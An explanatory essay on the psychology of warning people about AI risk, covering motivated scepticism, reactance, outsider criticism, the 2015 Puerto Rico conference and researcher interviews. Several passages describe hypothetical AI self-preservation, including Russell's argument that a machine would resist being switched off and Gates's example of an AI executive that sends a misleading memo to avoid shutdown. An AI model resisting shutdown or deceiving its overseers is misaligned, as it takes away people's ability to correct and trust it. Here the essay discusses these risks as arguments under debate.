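# How to tell people about AI risk when the news hurts or threatens them

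## Why a warning about AI can feel like an attack

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes severe harm, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Researchers, campaigners and some AI companies warn people about it, and some people reject the idea before weighing it. Such refusals are older than the field of AI risk. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed the objections he expected to the claim that machines could one day think. One of them, which he called "Heads in the Sand", holds that the consequences of thinking machines "would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing wrote that this argument was too slight to need a refutation and that "Consolation would be more appropriate".

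He went on to suggest the transmigration of souls as a consolation, so he was at least half joking, but his diagnosis was more serious. He thought the feeling affected most people who considered the matter, because people like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation and in no danger of losing its place. He expected it to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it.

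Later in the same paper, Turing answers a different doubter, who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and limited to one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines are like that by nature. Turing disagreed, and this time he gave reasons. He said the sample was too small and that many of the limits people had noticed came from how little the machines of the day could store. He offered no consolation, since this doubter was not upset. Both doubters reach the same verdict on thinking machines, but they need quite different replies. Defensive rejection means turning down a claim because accepting it would hurt, whatever the evidence, while reasoned disagreement means turning it down because its evidence or logic seems weak. Anyone who warns about AI will meet both, and they can look much the same from the outside.

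### What the news threatens

Turing asked whether machines could think. People who warn about AI today assume that machines may come to outthink us, and they worry about what happens next. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a well-known version of the argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that engineers build AI systems to pursue a fixed objective but cannot specify that objective completely and correctly. A machine with superhuman abilities would then pursue the faulty objective on a global scale. In his account, people couldn't just switch it off, because it could not reach its objective while off and so would have foreseen the attempt and taken steps against it. The bluntest message is the extinction warning, that advanced AI could kill everyone. People also hear about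 damage that AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, lost work and harm to vulnerable users.

This news can threaten a listener's safety, their livelihood, and their sense of being a good and capable person.

A warning about AI most obviously threatens people's sense of safety. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an essay by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, lists some everyday beliefs that the warning upsets: that technology serves us and is easy to control, that smart people are in charge and will make sure things turn out all right, and that we and our children will probably grow old. People rarely state these beliefs aloud, but much of their ordinary planning depends on them.

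The threat to livelihood is narrower and, for many listeners, more immediate. A translator who hears that software will soon do her work for almost nothing realizes that she may not be able to pay her mortgage. A researcher who hears that the world ought to stop funding his field may also fear for his income, even if nobody has mentioned his salary.

A warning about AI can threaten people's self-regard in two ways. It can hurt their pride in what their minds can do. PauseAI notes that many people never wanted to believe that a machine could make art, write books or beat them at chess, and Turing suspected something similar of intellectuals. A warning can also trouble the conscience of those who helped build the technology. PauseAI quotes an interview in which the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio explained why he had been slow to take the danger seriously. He said it was hard on the ego to accept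 that the work of decades might be very dangerous to humanity, and "I didn't want to think too much about it". His account, which he gave after changing his mind, shows that even someone with a deep understanding of the technology can feel this pressure, though we can't infer from it how many of his colleagues felt the same.

A single sentence can threaten all of these at once. Telling a machine-learning engineer with two small children that AI may kill everyone also implies that she should give up her job and has been doing harm for years. Psychologists have tried to soften such threats by first asking people to reflect on a value they hold dear, an exercise they call self-affirmation.

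### More proof for bad news

Motivated scepticism is the habit of demanding more proof for an unwelcome conclusion than for a welcome one. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated it in 1992. They told participants that they were testing them for an enzyme called TAA, and that the result was related to their risk of pancreatic disease later in life. The enzyme did not exist. Each participant had up to five minutes alone to spit into a small dish and dip a "chemically coated" strip in the saliva. Half had been told that it was good news if the strip kept its colour, and the other half that it was bad news. According to Everyday Psych's *Facts*, the strip was ordinary yellow construction paper, so it kept its colour for everybody.

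The strength of the design is that all the participants saw the same thing and only its meaning differed. Most of those with the good result dipped the strip once, saw no change and waited for the researcher to come back. Those with the bad result behaved as if the strip were faulty. They laid it on their tongues, shook it, wiped it, blew on it and redipped it up to 12 times, though that maximum doesn't show what was typical. Some pocketed extra strips to try again at home. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* includes a summary by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who says that people who hoped to see a colour change generally waited much longer before they accepted the result than people who hoped not to see one. In Gilbert's account the danger was lacking the enzyme, and in Everyday Psych's it was having it, but the comparison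 works either way.

Someone who feels healthy has some reason to doubt a frightening test result, and a surprising finding deserves a second look whether or not it is pleasant. It is harder to defend participants this way in another experiment by the same two researchers, where nobody's health depended on the answer. Participants judged a student's intelligence from damning information, revealed one card at a time, and were told to stop as soon as they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, in Gilbert's account, in search of the one card that would let them say something nice.

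Both groups in these experiments looked at the evidence. Ziva Kunda's review of the research of the period, *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), separates two goals that a reasoner may have. People who want to be accurate put in more effort, pay closer attention and choose the methods they think most appropriate. Those who want a particular answer choose the methods they think most likely to produce it, but they go only as far towards that answer as they can justify. This is why defensive rejection so seldom sounds like Turing's frank version. It usually comes with arguments, which the person giving them may find convincing.

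Something similar happens when people read arguments. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, gave participants arguments for and against affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. They also argued against the opposing arguments but accepted those on their own side uncritically.

Reactance is the urge to resist a message that feels like pressure on one's freedom to choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. When someone presses a person to give up something they believe they are free to do, it becomes more attractive, and the person may do it or defend it largely to show that they still can. This can happen even when the content of the message is not unwelcome. A smoker who had privately decided to quit may light up when his brother orders him to stop. Warnings about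 AI often come with instructions to leave a job, halt a line of research or sign a statement, and a listener can bristle at the instruction without having any view on the danger. *The Ultimate Decision Is Yours* offers an illustration from medicine. Patients in focus groups read articles that advised less testing and screening, and they called the advice "propaganda" and "stupid as hell". The study recorded attitudes and did not measure reactance, so the anger may have had other sources. Some of what the patients said was also reasonable. Several pointed out that high-profile campaigns had been urging them to get screened for years.

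### Why the reaction is understandable

PauseAI claims that most people first react to the idea of extinction by AI with "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief". It cites no figures for this, but the reaction is understandable and need not mean the person is foolish.

The claim is extremely grave. PauseAI compares the moment it sinks in to a cancer diagnosis, made harder because the listener can see nothing to do about it. Researchers study whether such "fear appeals" change what people do. Listeners may put the thought aside simply to get through the day.

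The claim is also hard to check, because nobody would be left to confirm a human extinction. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong so far, as PauseAI concedes. The technical arguments take time to follow and use a vocabulary that outsiders struggle to understand, so most listeners will never be able to examine the case for themselves.

Listeners who cannot judge an argument can reasonably try to judge whoever is making it. With AI risk, that is often a stranger or a company with something to sell. Some listeners conclude that AI firms are exaggerating the danger to attract money. PauseAI rejects this explanation but agrees that companies often lie, that many people in AI safety work for AI companies, and that billionaires fund some of the research. Someone who becomes suspicious because of these facts is not necessarily reacting out of fear.

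Accepting the warning may also mean changing careers, falling out with colleagues, or looking at one's children differently. The AI researcher Jeff Clune, whom PauseAI quotes, recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. Someone who dismisses the warning avoids all of this for now, and if the warning is false, they were right to do so.

All of these are good reasons to be patient with the listener, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Even seeking more proof can be useful or useless, depending on how the listener does it. Somebody with a worrying test result may discover a mistake by sending a sample to a second laboratory, but dipping the same strip for the twelfth time will show nothing that the second or third dip could not have shown. With AI, a useful check might be to ask an expert with no stake in the answer, or to read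 the best critic and the best reply carefully. Asking friends until one of them says that everything will be fine is like dipping the same strip again.

### Telling a defence from a disagreement

To tell which of the two they are facing, a speaker can ask whether the listener would accept evidence of the same quality if it supported a pleasant conclusion.

Suppose a man dismisses a survey in which AI researchers put a sizeable probability on disaster, saying that expert surveys are only opinion. If he would have quoted the same survey if the researchers had called disaster impossible, he is holding bad news to a higher standard. If he would have ignored it in both cases, his view of surveys is consistent, and the speaker should look for another kind of evidence. Suppose a woman argues that AI will not wipe out humanity because no technology ever has. The historical record is a reasonable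 place to start, but no technology has ever abolished cancer either. If she expects AI to do that within a few years, she trusts the record only when it is reassuring.

The test applies equally to people who believe the warning. Some of them treat a company's alarm about its own product as candour and the same company's reassurance as marketing. This can be legitimate, because "the same quality of evidence" has to include the interests of whoever supplies it, and a statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more trust than one that serves them. But believers then have to show that the alarm does go against the company's interests, which many critics dispute.

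Unequal scrutiny can also be fair when two people started with different beliefs. *Motivated Skepticism*, an entry by Nesov, PeerInfinity and Grognor on a forum for AI safety research, defines the fault as applying more scepticism to claims "that you don't like (or intuitively disbelieve)". It is right to include dislike, which, as the entry notes, is not generally evidence about whether a claim is true. But including intuitive disbelief goes too far, because that intuition may come from long experience. An engineer who has watched twenty confident forecasts fail is entitled to ask for more evidence for the next one, as long as she would be equally strict if it promised a golden age.

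Another check builds on a remark in Turing's paper that people who held the "heads in the sand" view would probably not be interested in any criteria for deciding whether a machine could think. Before presenting any evidence, one can ask the listener what they would count as a reason to worry more. A sceptic who replies "an AI system that deceives its developers when nobody has told it to" has named a criterion, and the two can look for examples. Someone who cannot think of anything may be defending themselves, but they may also be tired, put on the spot or new to the subject, so one silence proves little. The person asking should also be ready to say what would reduce their own worry.

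### Motives on every side

Even if the test suggests that a listener is being defensive, it doesn't show that their argument is wrong. Fear of losing his job may lead a man to argue that AI progress will stall, and he may still be right. Someone has to examine the argument to find out whether it is any good.

People in this dispute easily forget this point, even those who know it. Russell reports that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, attributed fear of new technology to ignorance of what it will do to "our sense of self and our livelihoods". Supporters of the warning cite the same two threats to explain why others reject it. Russell called Etzioni's explanation a "classic ad hominem argument", yet in the same article he attributed a denial by his fellow AI researchers mainly to tribalism. Still, he spent most of the article on the sceptics' arguments, and it is right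 to answer those before speculating about motives, if one speculates at all. PauseAI is less careful. It kindly asks its readers to empathise with people who call AI safety a cult or a conspiracy, but it also tells them that such explanations appeal mainly because they are comforting. A reader who believes that could stop listening to critics altogether.

Those who believe the warning have motives too. PauseAI ends its essay by inviting readers to join its movement and promising "very rewarding work" even in the face of the end of the world. Someone who has given up a career for that work would find it painful to learn that the danger was small. Others have friendships, grants or a reputation for foresight that depend on the danger being real. Research on politics gives neither side reason to think itself exempt. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* found that liberals and conservatives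 were similarly motivated to deny science that went against their attitudes.

### How strong the resistance is

A speaker might conclude from this that warning a threatened listener is useless or worse, and for a time psychological research seemed to support that conclusion. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim. Researchers came to call this the backfire effect, and the idea spread widely.

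The backfire effect has not held up well. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people, and included the polarised issues where backfire ought to be most likely. No correction reliably produced it. People generally accepted the facts, even those that embarrassed their own side. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) looked at experiments in which people read evidence and arguments on contested policies. Supporters and opponents both tended to move a little towards the evidence, by similar amounts, and rarely moved away from it.

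These results are more compatible with Taber and Lodge than they may appear. A person can rate an argument as poor and still move slightly closer to it. The people with the yellow strips also did more checking before they accepted the bad news, which is different from believing the opposite. This kind of resistance slows a listener down, so a speaker has reason to expect small changes, but it isn't a reason to keep quiet.

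These experiments mostly concerned politics, so their results may not fully apply to warnings about AI. It is easier to accept a correction about a government statistic than to accept that your life's work is dangerous. In most of the experiments, participants had also agreed to read what the researchers gave them, whereas people outside the laboratory can stop reading. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* let participants choose their own health information while under threat and found an overall tendency towards biased selection, though its results for perceived risk were not statistically significant. When someone warns about AI, the more likely failure is therefore that a threatened listener stops listening before reaching evidence that might have shifted their view a little.

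## AI researchers told that their field is dangerous, 2014 to 2019

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about why people might lose control of machines that surpass human intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings in public. Researchers who had spent their careers trying to make machines more intelligent heard, mostly from people outside their field, that succeeding might be catastrophic.

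Few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015, according to *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. They had some reason to distrust grand predictions. AI had already gone through "winters", when progress stalled and funders lost interest after researchers had promised too much. Warnings about superhuman machines could sound like the same exaggeration to anyone who remembered those years.

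### What the researchers replied

The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview, he said he didn't work on the danger of evil AI for the same reason he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He explained that people may one day settle Mars and overcrowd it, but that it isn't productive to work on that now.

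Ng made the comparison because he saw no realistic path from the software of the day to software that turns evil, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He said evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was so far off that he didn't know how to work on it productively, and he worried more about AI's effect on jobs.

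Ng's joke spread more widely than his reasons for it. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes a version that Ng gave at a conference a year later: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." This version sounds dismissive, and some people had heard the joke that way from the start. Members of a forum concerned with AI risk discussed the 2015 interview under the title *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). One member objected that Ng hadn't dismissed anything. Ng had said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, and this seemed accurate to the member even after looking into the issue. Conn reports that at a symposium in December 2015, Ng said he was glad other people were studying the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to spend his own time on it. By 2017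 he was also questioning motives. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports his view that hype about evil AI was serving to whitewash the more serious problem of job displacement.

In a passage that Russell quotes, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI compared "today's fear of killer robots" to older fears of machinery, such as those of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell thought Etzioni was accusing Musk and Hawking of Luddism, a term that comes from the English textile workers who smashed machines.

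In 2016, Etzioni responded to Bostrom by asking AI researchers in a survey when they expected superintelligence. 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which he described as beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the subtitle of his article, few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had not asked whether AI was a threat. Russell had taken the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years", although he was worried. Their article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a survey in which Bostrom had asked the most cited researchers in the field about the threat. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity, possibly as an existential catastrophe.

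The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think-tank, was harsher. In a December 2015 report, its president, Robert Atkinson, blamed "Luddite-induced paranoia" and spoke of "AI detractors", as quoted by his opponents, Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute. According to Russell and Tegmark, Atkinson argued that research on long-term safety was unnecessary, because superhuman AI was a long way off, and that such research might reduce funding for AI.

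In this debate, the threat to researchers' livelihoods was explicit. Atkinson feared that the warnings about AI would reduce its funding. Russell and Tegmark replied that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of debate, including a billion dollars for the newly founded OpenAI. Funding might have grown even faster without the warnings, but its growth made Atkinson's fear seem weak. They also argued that an accident would damage public confidence in AI more than research on preventing one would.

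One strange reply came in 2016 from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI. Its expert panel wrote in a report on life in 2030 that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

### Russell's diagnosis

As far as Russell knew, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and they did so during a period of very rapid progress. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Because the panel gave no argument, he looked for a motive, and he suspected "tribalism", an instinct among researchers to "circle the wagons" against what they took for attacks on AI. He thought it was odd to defend the field by promising that it would fail.

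His explanation is plausible, but he had no interviews or surveys to support it, and the sentence can also be read more charitably. It begins by mentioning the movies, so the panel may have wanted to calm readers who were picturing film robots, without thinking much about what software could ever do. That would be careless, but it wouldn't be a refusal to face a painful fact.

Russell then discussed about a dozen replies to the warning, which he grouped as "various forms of denial". Some have little substance. He had heard people argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, or that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will. Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook, said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. This reply casts the person giving the warning as an opponent of those benefits without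 addressing the warning itself. Russell replied that nobody thinks nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

Several of the other replies were real arguments. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered, as he did about switching a machine off, that a machine would protect itself to achieve almost any objective. They disagreed about whether real systems would plan that way. LeCun was also less dismissive than his place on Russell's list suggests. According to a summary in the forum discussion of one of his talks, he agreed with Musk that important issues would arise when human-level AI came near, but thought people should talk about them and not yet act.

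The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the program might understand the problems and cause them anyway, because its objective did not include avoiding them. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to remove any serious risk. Russell pointed to Chernobyl and added that a safety culture consists of people calling attention to what may go wrong. Russell's answers are good, and he was able to give them because Brooks and Pinker had explained their reasons.

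Ng's argument is the hardest to dismiss as denial. Russell asked whether we would wait until 2068 to prepare for an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. The example shows that a distant danger can need early work, but it doesn't answer Ng's other point, that he could see no useful work to do. Engineers facing an asteroid would know what they had to deflect, whereas Ng expected human-level AI to depend on ideas that nobody had yet had. Russell's second analogy is a better answer. He said that people were spending fortunes on making AI more capable but not on moving to Mars, and he compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what we would breathe there.

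Pinker and Zuckerberg were not AI researchers, and neither was Kevin Kelly, a technology journalist whose argument Russell also discusses. Loyalty to the research community can hardly explain why they agreed with LeCun, so his argument probably has some appeal of its own.

Russell's tone may also have provoked the reaction he described. He wrote that some arguments "hardly merit refutation" and ended by asking the AI community to give up "tribal name-calling and repeated exhumation of discredited arguments". A researcher who had offered LeCun's reason in good faith would find it listed as a form of denial and, a page later, called discredited. Three years earlier, he and Dafoe had accused Etzioni of springing a "trap" and called one of his arguments "nonsense".

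That earlier exchange ended with an apology and some agreement. Etzioni had quoted an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He apologised for this to Bostrom by email, and then again in his published response to Dafoe and Russell. In that response he also agreed with his critics that scientists should avoid personal attacks and judge the risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still disagreed with them on other points. He listened despite the sharp language, but he was answering two fellow academics who had given detailed reasons, and one exchange cannot show how the many readers who stayed silent reacted.

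### Why criticism from outside hurts more

Psychologists have found that people take criticism of their group worse when it comes from an outsider. They call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson described it in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (2002), based on three experiments. Researchers have since found it among nationalities, students, sports fans and others.

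In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness* (2019), Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre asked 118 University of Wyoming students to read a comment criticising Wyoming students for a lack of culture and diversity. Half were told that a fellow student had written it, and half that the same comment came from a student at Colorado State University, a nearby rival. Participants then had five minutes. They could write as much as they liked about whether the comment was accurate, and use the remaining time to solve anagrams, their actual task.

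Those who thought the critic was from Colorado spent an average of 129 seconds on their answer, against 90 seconds for those who thought the critic was one of their own. As a result, they solved fewer anagrams, 3.7 against 5.2. In their answers, 21% criticised the critic, compared with 3% of the others.

Yet the two groups disagreed with the comment to about the same degree. In this experiment, an outsider's criticism slowed people down and irritated them, but they did not think it any less true. When the researchers pooled five such experiments, they found less agreement with outsiders, but the difference was small. The slowdown was not statistically significant in an experiment where each solved anagram earned a ticket in a prize draw.

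Matthew Hornsey, who led the 2002 research, found little evidence that expertise or good arguments earn an outsider a hearing. He told the University of Queensland (2004) that Australians were just as defensive towards a foreign critic who had lived and worked in Australia for several years as towards one who had never been there. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013) found in *Shooting the messenger* that people rejected outside critics of their group regardless of the quality of the argument.

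The effect is reliable but modest. *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures* (Thürmer, McCrea and Beck, 2025) reports a test on 2,207 people in China, Canada and Japan, which followed a plan that other scientists had reviewed in advance. Participants read comments describing people from a certain country as difficult to work with. When the comment was about people from their own country, they found it less constructive and more threatening if it supposedly came from a foreigner. They also gave the foreign critic fewer lottery tickets, even though this reduced their own share. Most of the differences were between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation, so responses to insiders and outsiders overlapped a great deal.

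Wounded group pride, the usual explanation, can't be the only reason people resent criticism from outsiders. *Rules of engagement* describes it as a motive to value and protect one's own group, but Canadian and Japanese participants also rated outsiders lower for criticising a country that wasn't the participants' own. They had no pride at stake, so they may have thought it bad manners to criticise other people's groups. Chinese participants hardly did this, but they defended their own country more strongly than the others did.

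None of these experiments involved AI researchers, but AI researchers were in a similar position in 2014. A philosopher, a physicist and an entrepreneur had told them that their profession was endangering the world. According to this research, some of the researchers' irritation would have come even if these critics had made no mistakes. But it would be unfair to attribute all of it to the critics being outsiders. In the experiments the critics differed only in where they came from, whereas Hawking knew less than Ng about how machine learning worked. Outsiders can get a field wrong, so it is reasonable for a researcher to ask what they know about it.

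### A closed conference in Puerto Rico

The most careful attempt to avoid this problem began before most of these quarrels. On 2 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute opened a long-weekend meeting of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Its stated aim was to identify research that would help "maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls".

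Much of the way the Puerto Rico conference was organised made its warning less of an attack from outside the field. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee that included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, research leaders from Google and Microsoft, the president of the main international AI conference body, and Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Invited researchers could see the names of colleagues on the invitation, though some of the funding came from people who were already worried, among them the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn.

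The organisers kept the press out and applied what they called Chatham House rules, under which nobody could share a participant's talks or statements without permission. They said this was to allow candid and constructive discussion. Excluding journalists also let researchers admit to doubts without having them reported in the press. That spared them some awkwardness, because Hornsey found, in *Keeping it in-house*, that people considered outsiders a less appropriate audience for a fellow member's criticism of the group.

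The order of the programme also mattered. The first full session was about the economy and jobs, which Ng later called the more serious worry. The next asked how and when researchers might create human-level AI, and the organisers expressly put off questions about machines' goals and ethics until that afternoon. Bostrom and Musk did not speak until after that, on the second full day, in a session entitled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" By then the guests had eaten together several times and spent two long early afternoons in free time and small discussions on the beach.

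The organisers don't mention defensiveness in their account, so we can't be sure that they planned every detail to prevent it. But their choices fit what the psychologists found, because the people who had most to lose from the message helped to deliver it.

### What the letter gained and what it left out

An open letter followed the conference within a week. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, dates the letter to 11 January and counts more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The founders of DeepMind signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society. Bostrom, Hawking and Musk signed it too.

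The wording helped make this possible. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) begins by praising what AI could do, since "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". It then calls for research on how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Later experiments by Hornsey's group suggest that praise before criticism makes people less defensive, whoever is speaking.

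The word "robust" was also well chosen. Engineers are used to hearing that a system isn't robust enough, and they can hear it without feeling accused of immorality. Rösler and colleagues (2021), who were not studying AI, tentatively suggest that criticising a group's competence instead of its morality may reduce defensive responses, even when the critic is an outsider. A complaint about robustness concerns competence, and it gives engineers a problem they can work on.

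The letter came with a longer document listing such work. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), gave numerous examples of research that people could begin straight away. Ng had said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, so a list of suggestions that he could examine and criticise was a better answer to him than the asteroid analogy.

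Support for the letter grew quickly. The Stop Killer Robots (2015) campaign reported more than 4,000 signatures by 18 January. When AAAI printed the letter for its members as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor counted nearly 7,000 signatories, including many of the society's fellows. The total later passed 11,000, although not all the signatories were AI researchers. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that the conference had led Musk to give $10 million for research grants on AI safety.

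By the end of the year the argument had shifted, at least among those who took part in public debates. Conn wrote that participants at the December symposium disagreed mostly about when to start working on safety, and much less about whether to. Shane Legg of DeepMind called the subject "both overblown and underemphasized". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the press had presented as an opponent of Bill Gates, said on the radio that he and Gates agreed the issues needed attention. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, quotes him as blaming the dispute on "over-interpretation" of some words.

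Conn and Galef were writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had an interest in reporting success. The guests in Puerto Rico were also a selected group. Tegmark mentions in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that most of the AI researchers there put the odds of human-level AI within our lifetime above 50%. People who believed that were easier to persuade than Ng. Other things also changed in 2015, including the money and talent going into AI, so nobody can say how much the conference did by itself. The conference didn't end the hostility, since Atkinson's report, Etzioni's survey and the AI100 sentence all came afterwards.

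The letter attracted a broad range of signatories partly because it doesn't mention extinction or say how likely a disaster is, who would be responsible, or whether anyone should stop what they are doing. People who feared the end of humanity could sign it, and so could people who wanted safer self-driving cars. Two of its promoters, Russell and Tegmark, told ITIF that they aimed to ensure that AI research could continue, and Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that he wasn't advocating slowing it down.

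For those who sincerely held that view, the letter was honest framing, because it put first a part of the truth that researchers could accept. People who thought AI research should slow down got much less from it. They gained thousands of respectable allies for safety research, but none had agreed to slow anything. A researcher could sign the letter and feel that the problem was being dealt with.

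The letter's gentle wording did not prevent alarming coverage. Tegmark complained that within a day, media were describing it as "apocalyptic" and as a warning of a robot uprising. Researchers who had signed a call for robust systems could then find their names attached to the story they disliked.

### Why Baum thought rules could backfire

Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, tried to generalise from lessons like these in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). He distinguished two ways to influence people who design AI. Extrinsic measures are rules that require or forbid certain designs, and incentives that reward or penalise them. Intrinsic measures make designers want to build safe and beneficial AI. He thought that earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones were at least as important.

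The two interact because people react to being regulated. Baum's example of a rule that works is the law that makes dog owners clean up after their dogs. The authorities rarely enforce it, but most owners obey because they think it is right. As an example of a rule that would backfire by provoking reactance across a whole society, he mentions the belief that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more burnt flags. Burning one would become a protest against government repression, which would give people who had never thought of doing it a reason to.

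A rule about AI could fail in the same way, because it implies that researchers would not choose safe designs on their own. Those who already care about safety may find this insulting. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises Baum's argument that they may then look for ways around the regulation. AI researchers are good at finding loopholes, and regulators depend partly on their cooperation to know what happens inside a laboratory.

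Baum recommended using intrinsic measures either alone or together with rules, and wanted anyone designing a rule to consider how researchers would react to it. His intrinsic measures include building social norms through groups and conferences that openly favour safe AI, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, and framing the message so that beneficial AI appeals to them. The Puerto Rico meeting had used all three. He also suggested working with allies who need safe AI for their own reasons, such as car manufacturers and the military.

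Two of his other suggestions are less gentle. One is to stigmatize harmful work so that people are ashamed to do it, which campaigners would later try on employees of AI companies. This fits poorly with the rest of his advice, because researchers may resent being shamed as much as they resent being regulated. The other is to have researchers state publicly that they care about safe AI and to remind them of it when they act otherwise. The discomfort of the contradiction, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, may lead them to believe that they do want safe AI. This might work, but it would change their minds without giving them any new reason to think that AI is dangerous, and they could fairly object if they noticed.

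These examples don't show how often rules backfire. Cleaning up after a dog takes a minute, and most people already dislike dirty pavements. Giving up a profitable design or a promising line of research is a much bigger sacrifice, and goodwill may not be enough when a competitor goes ahead. Regulation can also bind people whom no conference will persuade. Baum noted that there was little research on promoting beneficial AI, so he drew on subjects such as environmental protection. His hypothesis about how AI researchers would react to pressure was sensible, but he had not tested it on them.

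## What machine-learning researchers said when asked, 2022 to 2025

Better evidence of how AI researchers react to warnings comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, who presented the main arguments for AI risk to 97 researchers in February and March 2022 and recorded their answers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations.

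### Ninety-seven conversations

Most of the interviewees were early in their careers. Their average age was about 31, and 38 were PhD students, while only three were full professors. Gates paid them for a video call of 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation described a study of how active researchers see AI and the future of the field, and Gates has pointed out that it didn't mention AI safety. An invitation to discuss human extinction would probably have put off the researchers most hostile to the idea.

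Gates began with open questions about what excited and worried the researchers, then asked whether AI would ever be able to do every job that people do now. Gates turned to danger only after that, with the example of an AI chief executive. Its owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but they can't translate those wishes exactly into mathematics. Gates asked what the researchers thought of the argument, known as the alignment problem, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, "and this is dangerous". In the second half of the example, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it sends them a memo that leaves things out. Gates asked whether such systems would have an incentive to keep themselves running.

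At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers called the first argument valid, and 55 called the second valid. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid.

Some of those who disagreed expected researchers to solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, or thought that testing would catch problems before release. Others said that designers wouldn't choose an objective that led to such behaviour, that alignment needn't be perfect, or that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven thought that humanity faced larger dangers. About a fifth said that AI would never become so capable, mostly because they couldn't see how progress at the time would lead to it. They answered before ChatGPT's release, so fewer researchers might say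 that now.

A speaker can answer objections like these, and some of them may be right. An interviewee may have picked the most comforting one, but the transcripts don't show whether this happened. The counts are approximate because one person sorted most of the answers into categories and nobody checked all of the sorting.

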